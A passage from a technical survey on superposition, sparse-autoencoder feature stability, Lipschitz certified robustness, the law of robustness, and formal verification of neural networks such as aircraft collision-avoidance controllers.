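The coherence bound for sparse codes requires a coherence below 0.11 if ten features can be active together. Even if the estimated directions are perpendicular, guaranteeing this requires each estimate to have a cosine above 0.998 with its true feature. Researchers who compare autoencoders often accept a cosine of 0.7 as a match. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for both.

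These are worst cases. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the errors in two estimates seldom combine this badly, so the estimated overlap will usually be close to the true one. That may be accurate enough for comparing networks, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 that explained about 89% of the variance. The remaining 11% corresponds to an error about a third as long as the activations' typical distance from their mean. If a feature lies in this unexplained part, the dictionary may have no entry for it, in which case no overlap computed from the dictionary will include it.

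### The jump in feature dimensionality

A summary of the weights can be unreliable even when the weights are known exactly. By convention, the feature dimensionality D_i is 0 when the network does not store feature i (v_i = 0). Tajfar and Tajfar prove that D_i jumps to 1 as soon as v_i has any length in a direction perpendicular to every other feature. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0), changing v₂ from (0, 0) to (0, 0.001) raises D₂ from 0 to 1 and the sum of all the D_i by 1.

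This jump can happen only if the other features don't span the whole space. In a network with heavy superposition they usually do, but D_i can still change very quickly when v_i is short. The rate of change can grow in proportion to R/‖v_i‖², where R is the spectral norm of the weights.

Ignoring short vectors does not solve the problem. In earlier work, Tajfar and Tajfar left out features shorter than 0.2, and in one toy network the sum of the D_i was 24.8% below the number of dimensions. This appeared to break the rule that the D_i add up to the number of dimensions. With the short features included, the sum was at least 99.7% of the number of dimensions in every network.

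Their replacement is the ridge leverage, which adds a small positive constant λ:

ℓ_i = v_iᵀ(WWᵀ + λI)⁻¹v_i

For any two weight matrices W and W′ of the same size, it satisfies

|ℓ_i(W) − ℓ_i(W′)| ≤ 3√3/(8√λ) · ‖W − W′‖

where the norm on the right is the spectral norm. The factor 3√3/8 is about 0.65, so with λ = 0.01 a weight change of size 0.01 can move ℓ_i by at most 0.065. No smaller constant works. With a single feature in one dimension, ℓ = w²/(w² + λ), and this curve is steepest at w² = λ/3, where its slope is exactly 3√3/(8√λ). The proof shows that adding features or dimensions never makes the slope steeper.

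Tajfar and Tajfar also regularise D_i itself by adding λ to its denominator. This adds a term, R/(4λ), to the stability constant, which raises the bound from 6.5 to 56.5 per unit of weight change when λ = 0.01 and R = 2. They prove that some dependence on R is unavoidable.

Ridge leverage is the more stable measure, but it cannot replace D_i. It reflects how well a linear decoder can separate a feature from the others, and in a plane a linear decoder can separate any two directions that are not parallel. For example, if two features of length 1 in a plane have an overlap of 0.9, both versions of D_i are about 0.55, but the ridge leverage with λ = 0.01 is 0.95. A network that reads each feature by projection, as in the earlier sections, still has interference from the full overlap.

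The jump does not undermine the certificates in those sections. The gain of feature i, ‖v_i‖²/√D_i, is the length of row i of G, which shrinks to zero along with v_i. A weight change of size h alters the gain by at most 2Rh. Computing the length of that row directly therefore gives a sound value without using D_i.

Regularisation is more useful than ignoring short vectors for comparing networks, because the result depends less on an arbitrary cut-off. Tajfar and Tajfar trained 12 toy networks with 400 features in 30 dimensions. For all 21 values of λ in a range they had fixed in advance, the regularised total stayed above 90% of the number of dimensions. The total that ignored short vectors fell below 85% in two networks. The regularised total still depends on λ, and it dropped to about 50% when λ was ten times the upper end of the range.

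### Certificates that a feature stays recovered

Tajfar and Tajfar also studied dictionaries in an artificial setting where the true features are known. They count feature i as recovered if some dictionary entry a_m has an absolute cosine of at least t with v_i. Suppose the nearest entry of a second dictionary lies at an angle η from a_m. By the triangle inequality for angles, the second dictionary also recovers the feature if

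angle(a_m, v_i) + η ≤ arccos t

With t = 0.927 the limit is 22°, so an entry 18° from the feature has a margin of 4°. A Lipschitz certificate uses the same argument, with class scores in place of angles. A similar condition guarantees that an unrecovered feature stays unrecovered.

The test used autoencoders with 1,024 entries. Each example mixed three of 384 random features in 100 dimensions. The threshold of 0.927 comes from a standard formula based on the largest overlap between true features. The table shows the share of features recovered after 10,000 steps for each of three training seeds.

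| Seed | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.927 | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.902 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.907 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.901 |

At the standard threshold, 55% of the features were recovered in only one or two of the three seeds. Much of this disagreement comes from where the threshold lies, since the average feature scores just below it. At a threshold of 0.8, each seed missed fewer than 3% of the features, so the seeds could have disagreed on at most 7%. The average best cosine, which needs no threshold, differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds.

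The certificates were not useful for any feature, either between seeds or between two checkpoints of the same run. The only ones that applied were for unrecovered features that also had no close entry in the second dictionary, so they added no new information. Between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the entries near a typical feature moved by 21° to 22°, while the typical margin was 3° to 5°.

The certificates work for small changes. In a synthetic dictionary that recovered 141 features, they covered about 134 after noise equal to 1% of each entry's length, but only 15 after noise equal to 30%. They were never wrong in any test. However, they can be very pessimistic, because an entry can move a long way around a feature while keeping the same angle to it.

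These guarantees concern the measurement, not the network's predictions. Retraining an autoencoder with another seed changes the list of measured features but not the network it describes, so the network's predictions and certified radii stay the same. Even when recovery is guaranteed at 0.927, features whose dictionary entries are perpendicular can have an overlap of 0.69. The test also requires the true features and both dictionaries, so nobody can apply it to a real language model or use it to predict how a future training run will turn out.

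### Agreement between seeds in language models

For real models, researchers can check only whether separately trained autoencoders agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that for an autoencoder with a 131,000-entry dictionary on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They regard such a dictionary as a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

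Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match with a cosine of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. The result depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
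| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 32 largest | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Keeps the 64 largest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most reproducible type of dictionary also left the most variance unexplained. Using it to bound the overlaps therefore reduces uncertainty about the directions but adds uncertainty about what the dictionary omits. More training did not remove the disagreement. In the type that keeps the 64 largest entries, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

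Studies define the share of matching features differently, so their results are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, reports both the share of features whose dictionary directions match above 0.7 and a stricter share that also requires the encoder directions to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space from run to run, although each run divides it into different directions. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 features in a shared plane and 80 in general position. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The overlaps between individual directions in such a plane depend partly on the seed, but a bound on how strongly the network responds to the whole plane would not.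 Tajfar and Tajfar list certificates based on subspaces as an open problem.

Removing unstable features from the GPT-2 dictionaries did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This is reassuring for average inputs, but a certificate must also cover inputs that strongly activate rare features.

The overlaps also affect which features reappear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70m, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. With 64 active entries, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. With 64 active entries, a randomly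 chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time, although they had expected isolated features to be the most reproducible.

To test whether crowded features match more often only because they have more neighbours to match by accident, Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. Matched pairs were active on the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation, which suggests that the matches were not accidental. If the result holds more widely, a researcher who keeps only reproducible features will tend to select the crowded ones and may overestimate the average interference.

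A measurement that agrees across seeds may still be unstable when inputs are altered. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that very small input changes can alter which autoencoder features are active without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

### Validation of the entropy-based count

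An aggregate measure can be reliable even when individual features are not. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested its effective number of features, the entropy-based count that sometimes rose under adversarial training, on 100 toy networks that store up to 20 features in 5 neurons. The count computed from an autoencoder's activity had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. Features per dimension, computed from the autoencoder's weights, did much worse, with values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference values ran from 1 to 4.

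The high correlation supports using the count to rank networks that differ a lot, since input sparsity ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. It is weaker evidence for ranking networks that differ only slightly, and it does not bound the error for any single network.

The count also depends on how strongly the autoencoder penalises activity. The researchers measured networks with 64 hidden units, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a weight of 0.01, it kept growing at every size they tried, because the autoencoder split single features into several. A feature that is rare in the sample adds almost nothing to the count, so the number of features can exceed even the plateau, and an attacker could still activate the rare ones.

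## Whether reducing interference costs capacity

If researchers could measure every overlap between features exactly, they could try to enlarge the certified radius by training the network to remove the overlaps. Whether this would reduce capacity depends on what "capacity" means. It can mean the number of features a layer stores, the number of parameters in the network, or the range of functions the network can compute. These can vary independently. For example, a network with a billion parameters can still pass all its information through a layer of 20 dimensions.

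### The overlap that cannot be avoided

Take n feature directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, as the columns of W. The earlier bound ‖W‖² ≥ n/m came from two facts about G = WᵀW: its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The same two facts also limit the overlaps:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m.
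2. The squared eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of all its squared entries, which *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) calls the frame potential. This sum is therefore at least n²/m.
3. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared overlaps add up to at least n²/m − n.
4. There are n(n − 1) overlaps in the table, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average one. The coherence μ therefore satisfies μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is the Welch bound.

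For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the spectral norm is at least 2.24, the squared overlaps add up to at least 400, and at least one pair of features overlaps by at least 0.20. The next table shows how these lower bounds fall as the layer gets wider.

| Dimensions for 100 features | Least ‖W‖ | Least total squared overlap | Least coherence | Most active features covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.24 | 400 | 0.20 | 2 |
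| 50 | 1.41 | 100 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 80 | 1.12 | 25 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last column assumes that every feature is either 0 or 1. If k features are active, an active feature's reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and an inactive one's is at most kμ. Using the same offset for every feature before the ReLU can separate the two groups whenever (2k − 1)μ is below 1. With 20 dimensions, this argument works for at most two active features, however well training arranges the directions.

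Better proofs improve the bounds but don't change the general pattern. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that when feature directions are well spread, a ReLU layer can find the active features in every combination of up to about √m features. For random combinations, the layer succeeds with high probability up to about m/log n. The √m limit is the relevant one for a certificate, because an attacker can choose an unfavorable combination.

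A layer can reach the Welch bound only if its feature directions form a tight frame in which all the overlaps have the same size, and *Two are better than one* (2011) notes that such a frame can contain at most m² directions. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m and hardly depends on n. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same 1/√m scaling for typical overlaps between strongly represented features, so doubling the width reduces these overlaps by only about 30%.

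The limit on total squared overlap is easier to reach, since every tight frame of unit directions reaches it. This makes the total a poor training target. For example, if the 100 directions are five copies of 20 perpendicular ones, the total is exactly 400, the same as the best-spread arrangement, but each direction then represents five features that no decoder can distinguish.

Even if the lengths vary, the Parseval penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² is at least n − m, or 80 here, whether the layer drops 80 features or keeps all 100 in a shrunken tight frame. Only dropping features or adding dimensions removes the overlap. Shrinking every direction equally leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor.

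The same applies to rescaling the readout. Shi and colleagues compare two linear ways of reconstructing independent features with equal variance σ² from a tight frame. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, projecting onto each feature's own direction gives a total squared error of 400σ², while the best linear readout gives 80σ². The best readout divides every projection by 5, which reduces the error from interference by more than it increases the error from shrinking the signal. If a classifier used these readings as its scores, the division would also shrink its margins and its Lipschitz constant by a factor of 5, so the average error would fall but the certified radius would stay the same.

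### What a layer loses by storing fewer features

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate how much error removing superposition adds. Two independent features are each active, with strength 1, on 5% of inputs. A one-dimensional layer can store both as h = a₁ − a₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs, so the expected total squared error is 0.005. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of 0.0475, more than nine times as large.

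In return, the first feature becomes harder to attack. By the gain formula, storing it alone lowers its gain from 1.41 to 1, so the safe distance grows by 41%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the later layers use the second feature.

Ordinary training does not take the safe distance into account. In a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues that the survey describes, the lowest average error comes from giving important features their own dimensions and dropping unimportant ones. Features in between can share dimensions, but only if their fourth moment is more than three times their squared variance. Sparse features can easily meet this condition. If training also penalises errors under attack, sharing becomes less attractive, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* the toy networks did store fewer features after adversarial training.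 (Trained image classifiers with spare width sometimes used more.)

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the later layers read the features. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and colleagues that if a single linear map must read every combination of up to k active features to within a fixed error, the required width grows almost as fast as k². An optimiser that searches for the sparsest explanation, such as basis pursuit, needs only about k·log(n/k) dimensions for n features, if the directions are suitable. With 50 active features out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, the linear map needs about 2,500 dimensions and basis pursuit about 265.

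A better decoder can save dimensions without reducing the overlap between features. But this saving applies to recovery from unaltered activations, and overlap still shrinks the certified radius for Lasso encoders.

### Parameters and the law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a universal law of robustness in 2021. It concerns N training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters. Suppose the labels contain some unpredictable noise, and the model's mean squared training error is lower than the noise level by ε. The model has then partly memorised the noise, and with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to logarithmic factors and a constant,

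L ≥ ε√(Nd/p)

A model with about N parameters can fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about Nd.

The law makes two main assumptions. The model must depend smoothly on its parameters, whose size may grow only polynomially with N and d. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. More precisely, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this.

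The proof works by counting functions. A fixed smooth function is nearly constant on random inputs, so its chance of matching N random noise values well enough is only about exp(−Ndε²/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about Ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

The number of parameters the law requires depends largely on what is assumed about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops isoperimetry and assumes only that the inputs are bounded. The resulting bound is ε√(N/p), without the factor d, so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with about N parameters. The paper also proves a bound of εN^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 input values each, N^(1/d) is 1.004, so the second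 bound has no practical effect. It matters when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studies an intermediate case in which large deviations from the average are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61N. Networks with Nd parameters exceed this limit for any realistic image size. Above it, Peter proves a weaker bound, which rules out a smooth fit only below about N√d parameters. He also constructs input distributions for which the weaker bound is tight up to a constant factor once the network is large enough.

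Ignoring constants and logarithms, a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 needs at least about 50,000, 2.8 million or 154 million parameters, depending on the assumptions made about images. Nobody knows which assumption best describes real photographs, so these numbers are a poor guide to how large a certified network should be.

The restriction on parameter size also matters. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer networks regardless of weight size, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. A smooth fit with these networks therefore requires on the order of one neuron per training example.

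*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law beyond squared error to losses closer to those used in classification. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers, where combining low training error with confident, stable predictions again takes about Nd parameters.

All these laws give necessary conditions. Wu and colleagues stress that extra parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not guarantee it. Peter cites a model by Bombari and colleagues in which a network with fixed random features stays fragile at every size.

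The laws also apply only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, which certified networks often don't. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, set the law aside because they want good predictions on new images rather than a perfect fit to the training images.

None of the formulas has a term for the overlap between features. Adding layers increases p without giving any layer more dimensions, so a network can satisfy the law and still store its features in superposition. But removing superposition by adding dimensions does require more parameters. If two neighbouring layers each need 100 dimensions instead of 20, the weight matrix between them grows from 400 entries to 10,000.

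### Functions that some certified networks cannot compute

Extra width and parameters do not help if a network's building blocks cannot compute the required function. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves such a limit for standard Lipschitz networks, which alternate linear layers of norm at most 1 with activations that act on one number at a time. The limit applies to attacks that may change every input value by up to ε.

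Suppose each input is a list of d zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether the list contains at least one 1. Any two different lists differ by 1 in some position, so a classifier could tolerate changes of up to ½ in every position. A linear classifier cannot come close to this:

1. In this norm, the absolute weights behind each score add up to at most 1. For the difference between the two scores, they add up to at most 2.
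2. At least one of the d inputs therefore has a weight of at most 2/d in this difference.
3. Switching this input from 0 to 1 in a list of zeros has to change the label, but it moves the difference by at most 2/d. The margin is therefore at most 1/d either before or after the switch.
4. The certified radius in this norm is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d) for one of the two lists.

The theorem extends the limit to standard Lipschitz networks of any depth and width, and to every non-constant rule that depends only on how many ones the list contains. For d = 100, the best possible guarantee for the whole dataset drops from 0.5 to 0.005.

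These networks also approximate the maximum of d numbers poorly, even though that function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. For numbers between 0 and 1, their worst-case error is at least ½ − 1/(2d). A constant output of ½ has a worst-case error of ½, so when d is large, these networks can do little better than a constant.

Other building blocks avoid the limit. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron computes the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries of its input and a stored vector, and two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function. MaxMin networks can also represent every Boolean function, but for some functions their depth must grow in proportion to d.

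This loss of expressiveness occurs even if every feature has its own dimension, so it does not depend on superposition, and a penalty on overlaps would not remove it. The proof applies only to this norm and does not limit the certificates for Euclidean changes reported earlier.

### Why certified networks fit their training data poorly

Certified networks tend to underfit, doing badly even on their training images. Researchers have blamed the Lipschitz constraint itself, the architecture and the training loss.

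A Lipschitz constraint alone does not prevent large certified radii on the standard datasets. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. For 95% of images, this distance was at least 4.06 on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. A function whose score falls steadily with distance to the nearest known example can therefore guarantee radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 for these images, while the usual test radii for CIFAR-10 are below 0.5. However, this function memorises the images and would probably do badly on new ones.

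Huster and colleagues blamed the layer-by-layer bound instead. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, but the product of the network's layer norms is 2. They proved that no ReLU network with a product of 1 can compute this function. When they penalised the product in small MNIST networks, the certified region grew at first. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The training images showed the same pattern, which is a sign of underfitting.

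Replacing ReLU with MaxMin solves the problem with |x|, but not every problem of this kind. Prach and Lampert proved that MaxMin networks whose layers have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot compute a simple zigzag of one variable, which rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and rises again. Their N-activation, which has this zigzag shape with learnable corners, can represent every piecewise-linear function of one variable whose slopes stay between −1 and 1. For certified image classification, though, they describe it only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin. The functions that MaxMin networks cannot represent may therefore have little effect on image classification, or networks with the N-activation may not learn to use them.

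Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suggested in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that architecture limits how well certified networks fit their data. LiResNet, an earlier certified network, stopped improving when it grew beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels, even though it still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that each layer's bound is slightly too high and that these errors multiply with depth, making deep networks far smoother than the constraint requires. They added eight large orthogonal layers to the end of the network and trained on higher-quality generated images. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 70.0% to 78.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.1% to 87.0%.

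These results are no longer the best, but they show that accuracy and certified accuracy can improve together under the same type of guarantee. They don't show how much of the gain came from the layers and how much from the images. LipNeXt's continued gains from extra width suggest that the earlier plateau came from the architecture rather than a general limit on Lipschitz networks.

The loss also matters, as Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal networks showed. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet's orthogonal layer together with a new loss, so comparing BRONet with older networks does not isolate the effect of either.

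Underfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because BRONet gained so much from generated images. Extra images help a network that generalises poorly, but they should do little for one that lacks the capacity to fit the training data. Reporting certified accuracy on the training images as well as the test images would show how much each problem contributes, and would take almost no extra work.

### Experiments that try to separate features

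Of the experiments described earlier, Parseval training and the sparse-coding dictionaries of Sulam and colleagues penalise overlap most directly. Only the dictionaries had certificates, and they did not require superposition. Neither experiment measures how much capacity a layer with more features than dimensions loses when overlap is reduced.

Other work aims for monosemantic neurons, each of which responds to one recognisable property. Monosemanticity is related to low interference but not the same. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45° relative to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features still don't overlap.

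Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether monosemantic features reduce accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its features. They made the features more monosemantic either by forbidding negative feature values during training or by passing the finished features through a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with all training labels correct and with 90% of them switched to a random wrong class.

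| Features | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong | ImageNet-100, correct labels | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5% | 35.7% | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54.4% | 39.1% | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 52.8% | 44.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% |

The more monosemantic features lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points when the labels were correct, but raised it by 3.4 to 13.7 points when most labels were wrong. They also did better on images with random noise. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a small share of the training images, the non-negative version had lower accuracy on those images but higher accuracy on new ones. The constraint apparently limits how much the network can memorise, and this loss of capacity helps when data are scarce or unreliable.

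These results do not show that the features became harder to attack. Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, and wrong training labels are a different problem from altered inputs. The experiments included no certificates. The study also did not penalise overlaps themselves, and a sparse autoencoder usually gives the classifier many more dimensions, which could account for part of its gain.

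Not everyone wants more monosemantic neurons. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes the opposite, a method for detecting such neurons during training and suppressing them.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites an experiment by Kong and colleagues in which reducing interference improved performance without changing the number of parameters. This is possible because the packing bounds depend on the numbers of features and dimensions, not on the number of parameters. A network can reduce interference by using the same number of parameters in wider layers with fewer connections between neurons. If certified networks could do the same, they could reduce interference without adding parameters, though the lower bounds on overlap would still apply at each layer's width.

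## From certified radii to guarantees about safety-critical behaviour

How much a certificate says about a network's safety depends on how closely its exact statement matches the failure that people want to prevent.

### What a norm-ball certificate covers

The certificates discussed so far show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and each one applies to a single input, norm and radius. A certified robust accuracy of 73% is measured on a particular test set, and the certified radius of a new input may be close to zero.

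The norm also determines which changes count as small. Nobody would notice if every value in a CIFAR-10 image were raised by one brightness level, but that change is longer than the smallest standard test radius.

A large certified radius can be a fault. For example, one aircraft may have to turn left to avoid another, but would have to turn right if the other were slightly further over. A good controller must give different outputs for these two nearby positions, so it cannot have a large certified radius at either.

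### Collision avoidance

In aircraft collision avoidance, proofs about neural networks match the safety requirement well. ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing, chooses its advice from a precomputed table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore compress the table into small networks.

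*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the standard set of 45 such networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The networks come with ten safety properties. Each property requires every input from a given region to produce an output from a given safe set, a form that *UR4NNV* (2024) describes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives an example that forbids the advisory "clear of conflict".

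Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, proved properties of this kind for whole regions of inputs. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

These proofs fit the requirement better than a norm-ball certificate would. People chose the regions for what could go wrong there, and the rule defines which outputs are acceptable, so the proof establishes more than stability.

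Safety Nets go further by using the table itself as the specification. An earlier version fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's output matches the table's. Where the proof failed, the system stored the table's output and used it instead of the network's. The networks matched the table about 95% of the time, and the stored outputs corrected the rest.

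Christensen and colleagues instead compared the network with the table at every grid point. Their networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system for horizontal manoeuvres was almost a thousand times smaller than the table. The grid check does not cover the points in between, but a Lipschitz certificate could cover some of them. With three inputs and a grid spacing of 1, no point is more than 0.87 from the nearest grid point, so certified radii above 0.87 would cover every cell. This cannot work where neighbouring grid points need different advisories, so those cells would need another rule.

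Agreeing with the table does not by itself prevent a collision, since that depends on how the aircraft move afterwards. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof that any controller whose actions stay within a certain envelope is safe. It checks that the network's advisories stay inside that envelope, which guarantees safety with no time limit.

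None of these proofs uses feature overlaps. The networks are small enough for a solver to handle, and their output is the behaviour of interest, so nobody has to find a feature that represents it.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

Image classifiers rarely have such a specification. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* gives a weaker guarantee instead, that the system refuses every successful attack of length ε or less.

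If an attacker changes the prediction by altering an input by a distance of at most ε, the altered input lies within ε of the decision boundary. Its margin is then at most √2·L·ε, so a detector that refuses every input with a margin up to this size catches all such attacks. These are exactly the inputs whose ordinary certified radius is ε or less, so the detector also refuses any unaltered image with a radius in that range.

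For an ordinary network, the known global bounds on L are so large that this detector would reject almost everything, so the study used local estimates of L instead. On CIFAR-10, its detectors rejected every attack the researchers tried within the limit, and 62–82% of those attacks also met the condition for a formal certificate. False alarms were a serious problem at larger limits. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained. On ImageNet, at ε = 0.1, the detector for a vision transformer caught all the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

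The 62–82% is a share of the attacks that the researchers generated, so it does not bound the success of other attacks. Only a valid global value of L gives such a bound, and that bound does not cover changes larger than the certified radius or images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

### A bound on an unsafe feature

Interference could matter for a different kind of guarantee that limits how much an input change can raise an unsafe feature's score. Suppose a toy layer with unit-length directions has a feature for some dangerous property, and unsafe behaviour starts when the feature's score reaches 1. If the current score is 0.4, an attacker has to raise it by 0.6. By the gain formula, an input change of length ε raises the score by at most ε/√D_i.

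| Feature dimensionality D_i | Largest gain | Score stays below 1 for changes shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no overlap) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 4.47 | 0.13 |

When 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each has a D_i of 0.2, and interference removes more than half of the safe distance.

If the score instead triggers an alarm, the attacker wants to lower it. A harmful input with a score of 1.3 no longer triggers the alarm after a drop of 0.3, which could take a change of only 0.13 when D_i = 0.2.

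If the layers of a deep network up to a feature have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the reading along any unit direction changes by at most L times the length of the input change. Applying this bound does not require knowing the overlaps between features, which can only tighten it for a particular feature. In the toy layer, no feature's gain exceeds L, and a feature perpendicular to all the others has a gain of 1 even if the rest of the layer is crowded and L is 2.24. Knowing the overlaps would therefore help most for an unsafe feature that is well separated from the others.

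To turn the toy calculation into a guarantee for a real network, researchers would need four things:

1. **The right feature.** Suppose the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the true one. The two unit vectors are then 0.14 apart, and for activations of length 5 their readings can differ by up to 0.7. That is more than the whole distance to the threshold.
2. **A sound bound on its overlaps.** This has to include overlaps with features that the dictionary missed.
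3. **A bound through all the earlier layers.** If they can amplify a change tenfold, the safe distance of 0.27 shrinks to 0.027.
4. **A link from the feature to the behaviour.** Someone has to prove that the network cannot behave unsafely while the score is below 1. If a second feature can cause the same behaviour, a certificate for the first does not prevent it.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes some progress on the first. It looks for the parts of a network responsible for a concept, repeating the search on random subsets of the examples, and keeps only the parts whose selection provably stays the same when someone edits a limited number of examples. The result is stable but, like a certified class prediction, not necessarily correct.

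### Obstacles in language models

The third requirement is especially hard for transformers. Attention multiplies pairs of token vectors to get scores, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the tokens with those weights. The multiplication makes attention's sensitivity unlimited, even though softmax itself has limited sensitivity. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is ½ in every standard norm, and reports measured values of 0.4995 and higher on the attention scores of two language models.

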